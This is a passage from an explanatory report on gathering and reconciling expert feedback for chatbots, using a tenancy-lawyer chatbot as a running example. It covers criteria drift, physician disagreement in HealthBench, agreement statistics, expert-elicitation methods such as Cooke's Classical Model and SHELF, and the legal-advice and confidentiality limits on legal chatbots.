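Experts don't always know their criteria in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* with EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and the user marks some outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then drafts several checks for each criterion, some in code and some as instructions for an AI judge, and keeps those that best match the user's marks.

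People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Nine people who built products with language models tried EvalGen on a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Two of them first required every item in an output to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most items were. Others found new kinds of mistakes and wanted to add criteria for them. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to reconsider what the rule about hashtags was for.

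Early marks can be misleading if a participant's standards drift. One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, even though they didn't think it was bad. Checks built to match those marks would apply a standard the participant no longer held. The nine participants were divided on whether the finished checks matched their marks. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8.

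Choosing criteria by hand doesn't guarantee good checks either. In a separate test on 84 outputs from a medical task, EvalGen's checks caught only a third of the bad outputs, the same as a fully automatic method. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while the automatic method caught 49%, but both methods also rejected 39% of the good ones.

EvalGen's participants were developers. *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) looked for drift among the five dietitians and five mathematics teachers mentioned earlier. These experts wrote their first criteria, read answers from three chatbots, and could then revise them. People who had used a dietitian or a tutor went through the same process, as did GPT-4o.

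The dietitians' first criteria were much more specific than anyone else's. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. One lay user asked for high-fibre foods. Lay users cared more about layout, short answers and diagrams, which the specialists mostly ignored at first. GPT-4o's criteria tended to repeat key words from the question, but they were the only ones to include language suited to a high school student. So a practitioner doesn't need to ask a dietitian about headings and reading level.

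The experts rarely changed their first criteria after reading the answers, but they did add new ones, some about layout and others about things the answers had left out, such as allergens. Szymanski and colleagues claim that experts in both fields wrote more criteria than lay users, especially after reading the answers. Their counts support this for nutrition but not for teaching, where the experts went from 14 criteria before reading the answers to 19 after, and the lay users from 15 to 20.

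The researchers also question how much of this was real drift. Some lay users added a criterion about staying hydrated after an answer mentioned it, and so did GPT-4o. The users may have realised that hydration mattered, or they may just have copied the answer. The allergen criterion seems more likely to be useful for other answers, since any answer about a cereal's suitability could leave allergens out. A practitioner could test a new criterion by applying it to answers the expert hasn't seen and checking whether the verdicts are right.

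Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any answers, but one of EvalGen's users thought everyone should have to look at 20 outputs first. A practitioner can do both by asking for criteria based on the user's question alone, then showing the answers and recording any new criteria separately. This keeps the chatbot's answers from influencing the first list, while still letting experts add criteria for faults that nobody would have predicted. Neither study measured which order leads to better criteria.

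Experts may also need help with the second list. Participants in the criteria study often said what they liked or disliked when they saw the answers, but struggled to turn those comments into criteria. The practitioner could let experts comment freely, then draft the criteria for them to correct.

### When a language model asks the questions

MYCIN's knowledge engineers chose each question based on the expert's last answer. A language model can now do this too. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation. They tested it with 388 people on three tasks: choosing articles to read, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept.

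Some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, answering open questions from it, or judging cases it made up. In the article task, two further groups labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from what they had told it.

The yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in all three tasks, though the study was too small to be sure of this for the bread task. Participants generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less. Their paragraphs were sometimes wrong about their own preferences. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. A website that used that paragraph as a rule would have rejected addresses from American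 universities.

Yoshida and colleagues tested their rubrics similarly, by predicting an expert's comments. Such a test can show whether the practitioner has understood the lawyer, but not whether the lawyer is right about the law. That problem hardly arises with people's taste in articles.

Li and colleagues recruited their participants online and from computer science courses, and left legal and medical decisions to future work. There is still little evidence on AI interviewers that question professionals. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) cite two 2025 projects, by Zuin and colleagues and by Kuks and colleagues, in which language models questioned employees to gather knowledge spread across an organisation. Cho, Funk and colleagues note that it is unclear how well knowledge collected this way supports later decisions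 or helps novices. It is also unclear whether a doctor would tell a chatbot as much as they would tell a good human interviewer.

A human interviewer can ask about steps that an expert has skipped. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) compared two sets of 20 explanations of an expert's judgements about fiction, one spoken in conversation and the other written alone. Three AI judges rated the reasoning in the spoken explanations far more natural, with an average score of 4.80 against 1.30. The written explanations contained more information for their length, and the spoken ones were not significantly more complete. The result is only weak support for interviewing, because Zou and Xu were the interviewer and the expert, and speech may sound more natural than writing regardless of content. However, they estimate that an hour of talk yields 10 to 20 usable explanations, so the method takes little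 time to try.

### Learning from what experts do

Cho and colleagues went further and left out the expert's explanation. They used 700 conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake in mathematics, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2. Each has one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert teacher. GPT-4o read examples of both and wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. An earlier study had produced a similar list of three steps by interviewing expert teachers.

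The researchers then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to five pupils' mistakes. Some had the steps from the interviews, some had one of three lists written by GPT-4o, and the rest had no guidance. People who used the steps GPT-4o had inferred from the experts' replies scored closer to the experts than those who used the interview steps. This fits the old complaint that experts know more than they can say, and Forsythe's advice to watch what they do.

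GPT-4o also rated the replies for how useful, caring and human they sounded. To check these ratings, the team had eight experienced tutors rate a sample of 40 replies, and the tutors agreed with one another fairly well on overall quality. But no pupil read the replies, so the study can't show whether the higher-rated ones would help pupils learn more mathematics. According to the paper, the inferred steps mainly captured how the experts communicated. A model might be worse at inferring why a lawyer advises one tenant to settle and another to fight if the reason depends on facts that aren't in the letter.

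For the legal-aid chatbot, the practitioner could ask the lawyer for past replies to tenants, with the clients' permission and their details removed. A language model could draft rules from these replies for the lawyer to correct.

### Ninety minutes with the tenancy lawyer

Suppose the lawyer can spare an hour and a half. A few days before the session, the practitioner might send a page about the chatbot, the purpose of the session and two or three tenants' questions. The case for this is mostly common sense. One of InstructAI's experts asked for material beforehand, and the data scientists interviewed for Ziva spent a lot of time preparing examples for their meetings, but none of these studies compared experts who had seen the material in advance with experts who hadn't. Sending it risks little, as long as the session still works if the lawyer hasn't read it.

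At the start of the session, the lawyer could write criteria from the tenants' questions, before seeing the chatbot's replies. The support for this is the small study of dietitians and mathematics teachers, which shows that specialists can write detailed criteria at this stage, but not that those criteria make a chatbot better.

The lawyer could spend most of the remaining time on actual replies, first commenting freely and then choosing between alternatives. Working from concrete cases has the broadest support of any practice here, from MYCIN's builders, the OpenAI workshops and EvalGen's users, though this evidence comes mainly from observation and interviews. In the one large experiment, Li and colleagues found that general yes-or-no questions also worked well, so a practitioner can still ask them once the lawyer has some cases in mind.

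When the lawyer proposes a rule, the practitioner can add it to the chatbot's instructions and immediately rerun the same conversations. InstructAI's experts and the clinicians in the OpenAI workshops wanted to see the effects of their changes, and PolicyPad's users relied on seeing them. This is good evidence that experts value these reruns and can use them to spot side effects. It is not known how much the reruns improve the final rules.

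Before the lawyer leaves, the practitioner should show them the first few replies again and ask whether their verdicts still stand. If the lawyer objects to a reply that seemed fine earlier, the practitioner should ask what changed and correct the first verdict before anyone trains a model or an AI judge on it.

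## What can be done when experts disagree?

If a practitioner shows the chatbot's replies to a second tenancy lawyer, the two lawyers will probably disagree about some of them. One might pass a reply that urges the tenant to pay within three days, while the other fails it for not explaining how to check that the notice is valid. Before training on either verdict, the practitioner needs to know roughly how often such conflicts occur and why. Doctors have judged enough chatbot answers for researchers to study both questions.

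### 60,896 verdicts on health answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations on seven themes, such as emergencies and global health. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make a model fail. The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in all, and an AI judge scores the answers against these rubrics.

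To check the judge, OpenAI also asked physicians to apply some of the criteria themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Each verdict records whether one answer met one of 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, answer and criterion. Nearly all cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

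Physicians may disagree because some are stricter than others or because some criteria are harder to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a single statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in verdicts each effect explains. The physician's identity explained 2.4% and the criterion 15.8%, which left 81.8% to the particular case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing harsh graders would have barely reduced disagreement.

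The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians. Some of it comes from differences between answers that every physician would recognise, as when one answer tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't. It also includes differences in how physicians read a particular answer, and inconsistency in each physician's own grading. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate these last two because no physician graded the same case twice. The inconsistency could be large, since in a study they cite, pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

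For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group judgement by physicians recorded whether the user's question involved any uncertainty, and of what kind.

| Type of uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds that experts disagreed were 2.55 times as high for questions with missing context or ambiguous wording (0.39) as for questions with no uncertainty (0.15). Odds here are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference to the odds.

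A doctor can see that an answer should admit doubt about a treatment without knowing whether the treatment works. It is harder to judge whether an answer should have asked for more context. The physicians disagreed most on criteria about whether an answer sought more context, in 30.0% of cases. For example, if a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's age or weight, one doctor may pass an answer that lists doses by age, while another fails it for not asking.

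When a test question leaves out relevant facts, practitioners can add them or state in the rubric what a good answer does without them. This may not help much, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nobody reran the cases with the missing facts added.

### How much agreement is enough?

"Split on 22.5% of cases" counts any disagreement, however small. With five graders, a vote of four to one counts the same as a vote of three to two. A finer measure is the share of pairs of graders who disagree:

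2 × passes × fails / (*n*(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of graders

Five graders make ten pairs. If they split three to two, each of the three disagrees with each of the two, so six of the ten pairs disagree and the share of disagreeing pairs is 0.6. A four-to-one split gives 0.4. With two graders, the share can only be 0 or 1, and any disagreement is a tie, so most of HealthBench's disagreements have no majority verdict.

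Percentages of agreement also look better when one verdict is much more common than the other. HealthBench's physicians passed 77% of answers. Two graders who each passed 77% at random, without reading anything, would both pass an answer 59% of the time (0.77 × 0.77) and both fail it 5% of the time (0.23 × 0.23). They would agree on about 65% of cases by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

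Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two physicians agree on 77.5% of cases and would agree on 64.6% by chance, kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. This is an illustration and not HealthBench's exact figure, because some cases have more than two graders. But it shows that kappa can be low even when the percentage of agreement is fairly high. The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's mental health clinicians is hard to interpret without knowing how often they approved of a reply, because that affects how often they would agree by chance.

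Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can fall even as the percentage of agreement rises. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked answers from several models as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a small model that was seldom right, and on 82.9% of those from a larger one. But kappa was 0.618 for the small model and 0.656 for the larger, because graders who mark almost every answer incorrect will often agree by chance. Practitioners should therefore report both figures, along with the share of answers marked correct.

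For ratings on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from the raters and from error. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, calculated it for three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies on mental health. After spending 90 minutes together going over the rating scales and discussing practice examples, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities, and anything under 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD.

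The experts agreed least on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Expert A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, C explained that a high mark required the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

These are large personal differences, whereas in HealthBench it hardly mattered which physician answered. The tasks may explain the contrast, since HealthBench asked for a yes or no on a written criterion, while the psychiatrists rated a broad quality on a five-point scale. Three people are also too few to show how psychiatrists in general would differ.

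Better measurement seems able to remove some of the disagreement, although Jafari and colleagues conclude that it would not. A practitioner could replace "makes its limits clear" with two criteria, one for stating that the chatbot is an AI and one for suggesting professional help. A and C would probably agree on whether a reply met each one, but they would still disagree about how many points each is worth.

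### Collecting more votes

The usual response to conflicting labels is to ask more people and take the majority or the average. This works well when there is a correct answer and people make errors independently. If each doctor is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%.

Each extra vote helps less than the last, and the gains depend on the errors being independent. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people labelling images and found that agreement rose steeply with the first few labellers but little after six to eight. When the simulated labellers belonged to two sizeable camps with different conventions, agreement stayed low even when more labellers were added. Similarly, asking thirty more psychiatrists whether chatbots must identify themselves as AI would show how many side with Expert C, but not whether C is right.

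An AI developer can collect fewer verdicts by asking a third doctor only when the first two disagree. If the first two agree, a third can't change the majority. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, 100 cases would need about 223 verdicts instead of 300, with the same majority verdict on every case.

Predicting which cases will divide people would be cheaper still. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) had moderate success at this and suggests assigning more raters to the items most likely to divide opinion. But Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict disagreement among physicians. Their best model used features such as the length of the answer. Given one case that divided the physicians and one that didn't, it would identify the divisive case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

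Which items people disagree on also depends on how the question is asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers twice, once by rating each answer and once by choosing between the two. The two formats produced strong disagreement on mostly different items. Combining both sets of labels still gave no clear answer for the contested items, and had much the same effect as discarding them. The students were not experts in anything the chatbot discussed, so doctors might be more consistent. When two doctors disagree, it would still be worth rewording the question for them before paying a third to answer it.

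With a fixed budget, more votes on each case mean fewer cases. A budget of 600 verdicts is enough for two doctors to judge each of 300 answers, or for five to judge each of 120. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough budget, it can be better to judge new items than to judge the same ones again. However, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that comparisons between systems needed more raters once the analysis allowed for each rater's habits. On a set of toxic comments, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. Few projects could afford 20 cardiologists per answer. For most teams, it probably makes sense to cover many cases with two doctors each and save extra votes for cases where a wrong label could do serious harm.

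### Settling the conflict

In adjudication, experts review conflicting judgements and settle them. Two lawyers who disagree about an eviction notice might discover in five minutes that they had different states in mind. Breaking the tie with a third vote would have hidden why they disagreed, but an adjudicator can add the state to the question or write one criterion for each state.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses adjudication to build a test of how well models help clinicians. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, reports that 190 physicians contributed and that three or more worked on every example, in three phases:

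1. One physician holds a conversation with the model, writes a rubric for its answer and rates the answer from 1 to 7.
2. Another physician independently reviews the example, checking that it is realistic and difficult and that the rubric is good.
3. In the final adjudication, physicians resolve anything still ambiguous and confirm that the example is clinically accurate and relevant.

The process produced 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. About a third came from physicians who were trying to find the model's weaknesses, and OpenAI chose difficult conversations about 3.5 times as often as their share of the candidates would imply.

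OpenAI then had physicians with relevant specialties write their own answers, without AI or a time limit. GPT-5.4 scored the physicians' and the models' answers against the rubrics, with a penalty for length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the overall scores, and OpenMFM breaks them down by task.

| | ChatGPT for Clinicians (runs GPT-5.4) | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
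|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |
| Advice on patients' care | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

The physicians fell furthest behind in writing and documentation. They were statistically tied with ChatGPT for Clinicians on difficult conversations that came from ordinary use rather than from deliberate attempts to find faults. Among other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.

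OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and graded the answers with its own model, which may have helped its products. Choosing conversations that its models found difficult would have had the opposite effect. Independent runs with newer models give even higher scores. In *InclusionMed* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored between 56.5 and 74.0 in each of six specialties.

The physicians' low score may also partly reflect disagreement. Specialists with unlimited time earned less than half the available points on rubrics written by other physicians. They must have lost some points for real omissions, but they may have lost others for leaving out things that the rubric's author thought essential but an equally good doctor would not include. Three physicians reviewing one rubric can agree that everything in it is reasonable, even though each would have written a different one.

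Adjudication has drawbacks too. It takes several experts' time, and a junior doctor may give way to a senior one without being persuaded. To guard against this deference, the team can collect written verdicts before the discussion and keep them to compare with the final ones. If most of the changes are towards the same person's view, the final verdicts may reflect that person's opinion rather than a consensus.

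### Keeping the disagreement as information

A team can also keep every verdict instead of reducing them to one label. If seven doctors pass an answer and three fail it, the team records a 70% pass rate. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that this would let a test distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. A model that fails where all ten doctors agree has a much clearer fault than one that fails where only six of ten do, and a team could report the two separately.

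A reward model trained on averaged ratings tends to reflect the majority's preferences and leave out everyone else's, a finding Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute to Siththaranjan and colleagues. Dsouza and Kovatchev also describe a method by Poddar and colleagues that learns to distinguish groups of users with different preferences, and report that it outperformed existing approaches by 10% to 25%. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods of this kind for mental health, because if one psychiatrist gives a rating of 4 and another gives a 2, the average of 3 is neither psychiatrist's opinion.

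However, keeping the disagreement doesn't settle how the chatbot should behave. If 40% of experts think it should remind a user that it is an AI, it still has to either give the reminder or not. Sometimes it can describe both views, as a doctor might tell a patient that surgeons differ about an operation. But a person in crisis is unlikely to benefit from hearing how psychiatrists disagree, so someone has to choose which view the chatbot will follow.

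### When experts disagree about a number

Sometimes a practitioner needs an estimate rather than a verdict. For example, knowing how often tenants who ignore a notice lose their homes would help the practitioner decide how strongly a chatbot should warn against ignoring one. If no records exist, the practitioner may have to ask lawyers to guess. Researchers have developed structured methods for combining such guesses, mostly for subjects like volcanic hazards and food poisoning.

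Roger Cooke's Classical Model, from 1991, gives more weight to experts who prove good at expressing their own uncertainty. Calleo (2026) describes the method in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Each expert first answers seed questions whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into these bins over many questions.

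The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern, as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since "between 30% and 40%" is more useful than "between 5% and 90%". The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions.

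Suppose three lawyers each answer 20 seed questions about housing courts. The expected result for a perfectly calibrated lawyer would be 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bins. The information scores are invented, but the calibration scores are calculated from the counts.

| | Lawyer A | Lawyer B | Lawyer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 2, 9, 7, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
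| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.006 |
| Information | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Product | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.015 |
| Weight, if the cut-off excludes C | 53% | 47% | 0% |

Lawyer C gave the narrowest ranges, but 8 of the 20 true values fell outside them, when about 2 should have. Suppose the practitioner then asks how likely it is that more than half of the tenants who ignore a notice lose their homes, and A says 20%, B 60% and C 95%. Cooke's weights, which are zero for C, give 0.53 × 20% + 0.47 × 60%, or about 39%. Equal weights give 58%.

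The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The experts practise on a toy problem, then declare their interests and the evidence they are relying on. Each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles for the quantity they are estimating. A facilitator turns these into curves and shows them to the group, which discusses the differences. The facilitator then asks the experts what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they needn't abandon their own opinions. Finally, the facilitator shows them what their answer implies so that they can revise it.

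In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research the question and make private estimates, then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss why they differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these, with equal or unequal weights. The experts don't have to agree, so one who remains unconvinced can keep an unusual estimate.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

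The choice of weights can make a large difference. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine clinicians answered 14 seed questions and then estimated how likely various elderly patients were to die within 30 days. Cooke's method gave two surgical residents 93% of the weight. The combined estimates ranged from 11.9% to 50.8% across the patients with Cooke's weights, and from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights.

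Cooke and Goossens compared the two approaches in 45 studies, and Cooke's weights scored higher in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same seed questions that had determined the weights, and measured success by the same formula, calibration times information. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the weights would do better on other questions.

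Other comparisons are less favourable to performance weights. In *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of the causes of food poisoning, equal weights tended to give better calibrated results, while performance weights gave much narrower ranges. Williams and colleagues cite one earlier comparison with the same pattern and another in which the two approaches did about equally well. In their own study, experts made estimates for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. SHELF did best, but Cooke's weights and equal weights also beat the individual experts. This was a single exercise, so it is weak evidence for choosing SHELF elsewhere.

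The seed questions are the weakest part of Cooke's method. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgements. Most studies have no more than a few dozen. Calleo adds that seed questions are often related, as when several are about the same quantity in different regions, so one unusual event that affects them all can make a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. In three studies Calleo examined, 18 to 21 related questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

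For a small AI project, equal weights and a structured discussion are a sensible default. The case for performance weights is strongest when narrow ranges matter and the team has plenty of good seed questions, which take time to write. Cooke's method also can't help with most feedback on chatbots, because seed questions need known answers and a question such as whether a reply was kind enough doesn't have one.

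### When the disagreement is about values

Some experts agree on the facts and still recommend different things. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a psychiatric patient could be held against their will or discharged. The dilemmas involved conflicts between four values: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Agreement beyond chance, measured with a version of kappa for many raters, was only 0.244.

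The results show that a doctor's choice can depend on priorities that medical ethics deliberately leaves unranked. They don't show how often doctors disagree about values in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the cases to be divisive. When asked the same question ten times, a typical language model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent where the physicians were divided. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but Chandak and colleagues warn that a single widely used chatbot would apply the same priorities to everyone who asks.

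An oncologist can estimate how many months a treatment will add to a patient's life, but medical training gives them no special authority to decide whether those months are worth spending in hospital. That decision normally belongs to the patient, so the physicians' feedback should help the chatbot explain the options and ask what matters to the user. Training it to recommend whatever most of the panel preferred would take the decision away from the patient.

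Other choices can't be left to the user, because they have to be the same for everyone or because they arise when the user can't make them. One example is how readily a chatbot urges a suicidal person to call an emergency number. The organisation that runs the chatbot has to make these choices, because it is responsible for the consequences. Experts can tell it what each option is likely to do, and the people affected, including former patients, can tell it which risks they would accept. The organisation should then write down the rule, the reasons for it and the objections to it.

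An organisation that averages its experts' scores is still choosing how to settle their disagreement, but it doesn't know what it has chosen. If it instead follows Expert C and has the chatbot remind users in every reply that they are talking to an AI, it should also consider what Expert B, the third psychiatrist, warned: that a safe reply can be so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again.

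## What is different about feedback from lawyers and policymakers?

Most large studies of expert feedback on chatbots seem to involve doctors. HealthBench, for example, involved about five times as many physicians as JudgmentBench involved lawyers. There is even less evidence about policymakers than about lawyers.

Some lessons from medicine should carry over, such as working from specific cases. But correct legal advice depends more on location than correct medical advice does. Two tenancy lawyers in neighbouring states may give opposite advice on the same eviction notice and both be right, whereas doctors in Ohio and Kenya would both treat crushing chest pain as an emergency. Policymakers often give feedback about what a system should be for, so a developer needs to know whether those policymakers have the authority to decide that.

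### When should a chatbot give legal advice?

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) put this question to 20 legal experts in seven online workshops in August 2023. They were 12 practising attorneys, four law teachers, three law students and a legal researcher, nearly all in the United States. OpenAI funded the work through a grant programme.

The researchers collected 33 cases about families, crime, housing and work. Some came from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help, and others from legal practice. Each workshop used 20 of these, along with seven ways a chatbot might respond, from a refusal to a recommended course of action. Participants had 10 to 15 minutes to pick two to four cases, choose or write a response to each, and note what had influenced them. They then compared their reasons for about half an hour.

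The researchers identified 25 considerations, which they call dimensions, from the notes and transcripts and sorted them into four groups. The last column shows how each group applies to the tenant with the three-day notice.

| Group | Examples | A question about the eviction notice |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Location, legal knowledge, money and time, reliability of their account | Does paying within three days end the matter where the tenant lives? |
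| The question | Relevant facts, relevant law, the kind of answer wanted | What does the lease say about late rent? |
| The AI system | Accuracy, awareness of context, confidentiality, accountability, bias | Could the landlord's lawyer get hold of the conversation? |
| The effects | Harm to the user or to other people | Who else would lose their home? |

Participants repeatedly raised the problem of missing facts. One was "so nervous" about a chatbot giving advice when so much was unknown. Lawyers also don't assume that a client's account is complete or accurate, and they spend much of a first meeting asking questions. So a lawyer grading a reply to a two-sentence message may be unable to tell whether it is right.

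As with incomplete medical questions, the practitioner can either supply the missing facts or have the lawyer check whether the chatbot asked for them. A chatbot could do well on one test and badly on the other, so it makes sense to run both.

Most participants preferred responses in the middle of the range, which gave information or helped users think through their question. Nobody chose a bare content warning, and few wanted the chatbot to recommend an action. Participants who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personal answers. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and participants picked their own cases, so lawyers in general may have different preferences.

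The workshops produced a good checklist, but participants agreed much less about how the chatbot should respond. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how each consideration should change an answer. Some of the worries may have faded since 2023, when a New York attorney was sanctioned for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, but a more accurate model would still need information about which state the tenant lives in.

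### Legal information and legal advice

Professional rules also affect what lawyers will approve. In many US states, giving legal advice without a licence is an offence called the unauthorised practice of law, but unlicensed people can generally provide legal information. In California, for example, a paralegal may gather facts and look up the law but may not advise a client. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A profession at the crossroads* (2024) explains that legal advice has traditionally meant applying legal information to specific facts, which language models can now do.

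Cheong and colleagues illustrate the distinction with IRAC (issue, rule, analysis, conclusion), a method that law students learn. The issue and the rule are information, while the analysis and the conclusion are closer to advice. For the tenant, the issue might be whether the notice means they have to leave, and the rule might be that only a court can order an eviction. The analysis would apply that rule to the tenant's notice and lease, and the conclusion might be that the tenant should pay by Friday.

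The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Guidance for court staff in Texas lets them explain how to file a small claim, but not whether a small claim would be better than another kind of lawsuit. In a 1966 Connecticut case, a court found that even publishing a booklet about trusts and tax crossed that boundary. Several workshop participants wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions, as lawyers do in a first meeting, but one objected that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them starts to make the AI "become your lawyer".

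This makes a lawyer's low rating hard to interpret. The lawyer may think the reply is legally wrong, or that it is correct but only a licensed lawyer should give it. If the practitioner trains on the ratings alone, the chatbot may learn to give vague replies even when it could answer correctly. It would be better to ask separately whether the reply is correct, whether the tenant would be safer for following it, and whether a chatbot should be allowed to give it.

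Lawyers can explain the rules that bear on this last question, but they shouldn't have the only say. They have a financial interest in keeping the work for themselves, and critics have long argued that the rules on unauthorised practice prevent people who can't pay a lawyer from getting affordable help. Courts and legislators can change these rules.

Legal experts may also want limits on how a project describes their role. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling* (2024), people with legal training reviewed AI-written teaching material. The paper states that their participation was not legal advice, and that calling them legal experts does not imply they are licensed to practise. A tenancy lawyer might agree to correct a chatbot's answers but refuse to let the company advertise them as "approved by lawyers".

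### What lawyers and tenants can safely share

The most useful test cases would often be the lawyer's own, because the lawyer knows what the client left out at first and how the case ended. But lawyers must keep their clients' affairs confidential, and removing names may not be enough. If a landlord in a small town evicted a family for keeping a goat, many residents could identify the people involved.

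Projects can use public posts instead, as Cheong and colleagues did after editing the wording to protect people's identities. But a post contains only what its author thought to mention, which usually doesn't include the lease or the outcome. The lawyer can also invent a case with the same legal difficulty as a real one, or describe a general pattern, such as tenants who ask for help only after the deadline has passed, without revealing anything about a particular client.

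What tenants tell a chatbot could also be used against them. What they tell their lawyer is usually privileged, so the other side can't demand to see it. Conversations with a chatbot typically lack this protection, and a court can order the company to hand them over. If the chatbot asks why the rent is late and the tenant admits to spending it on a holiday, the landlord's lawyer might later use that admission in court.

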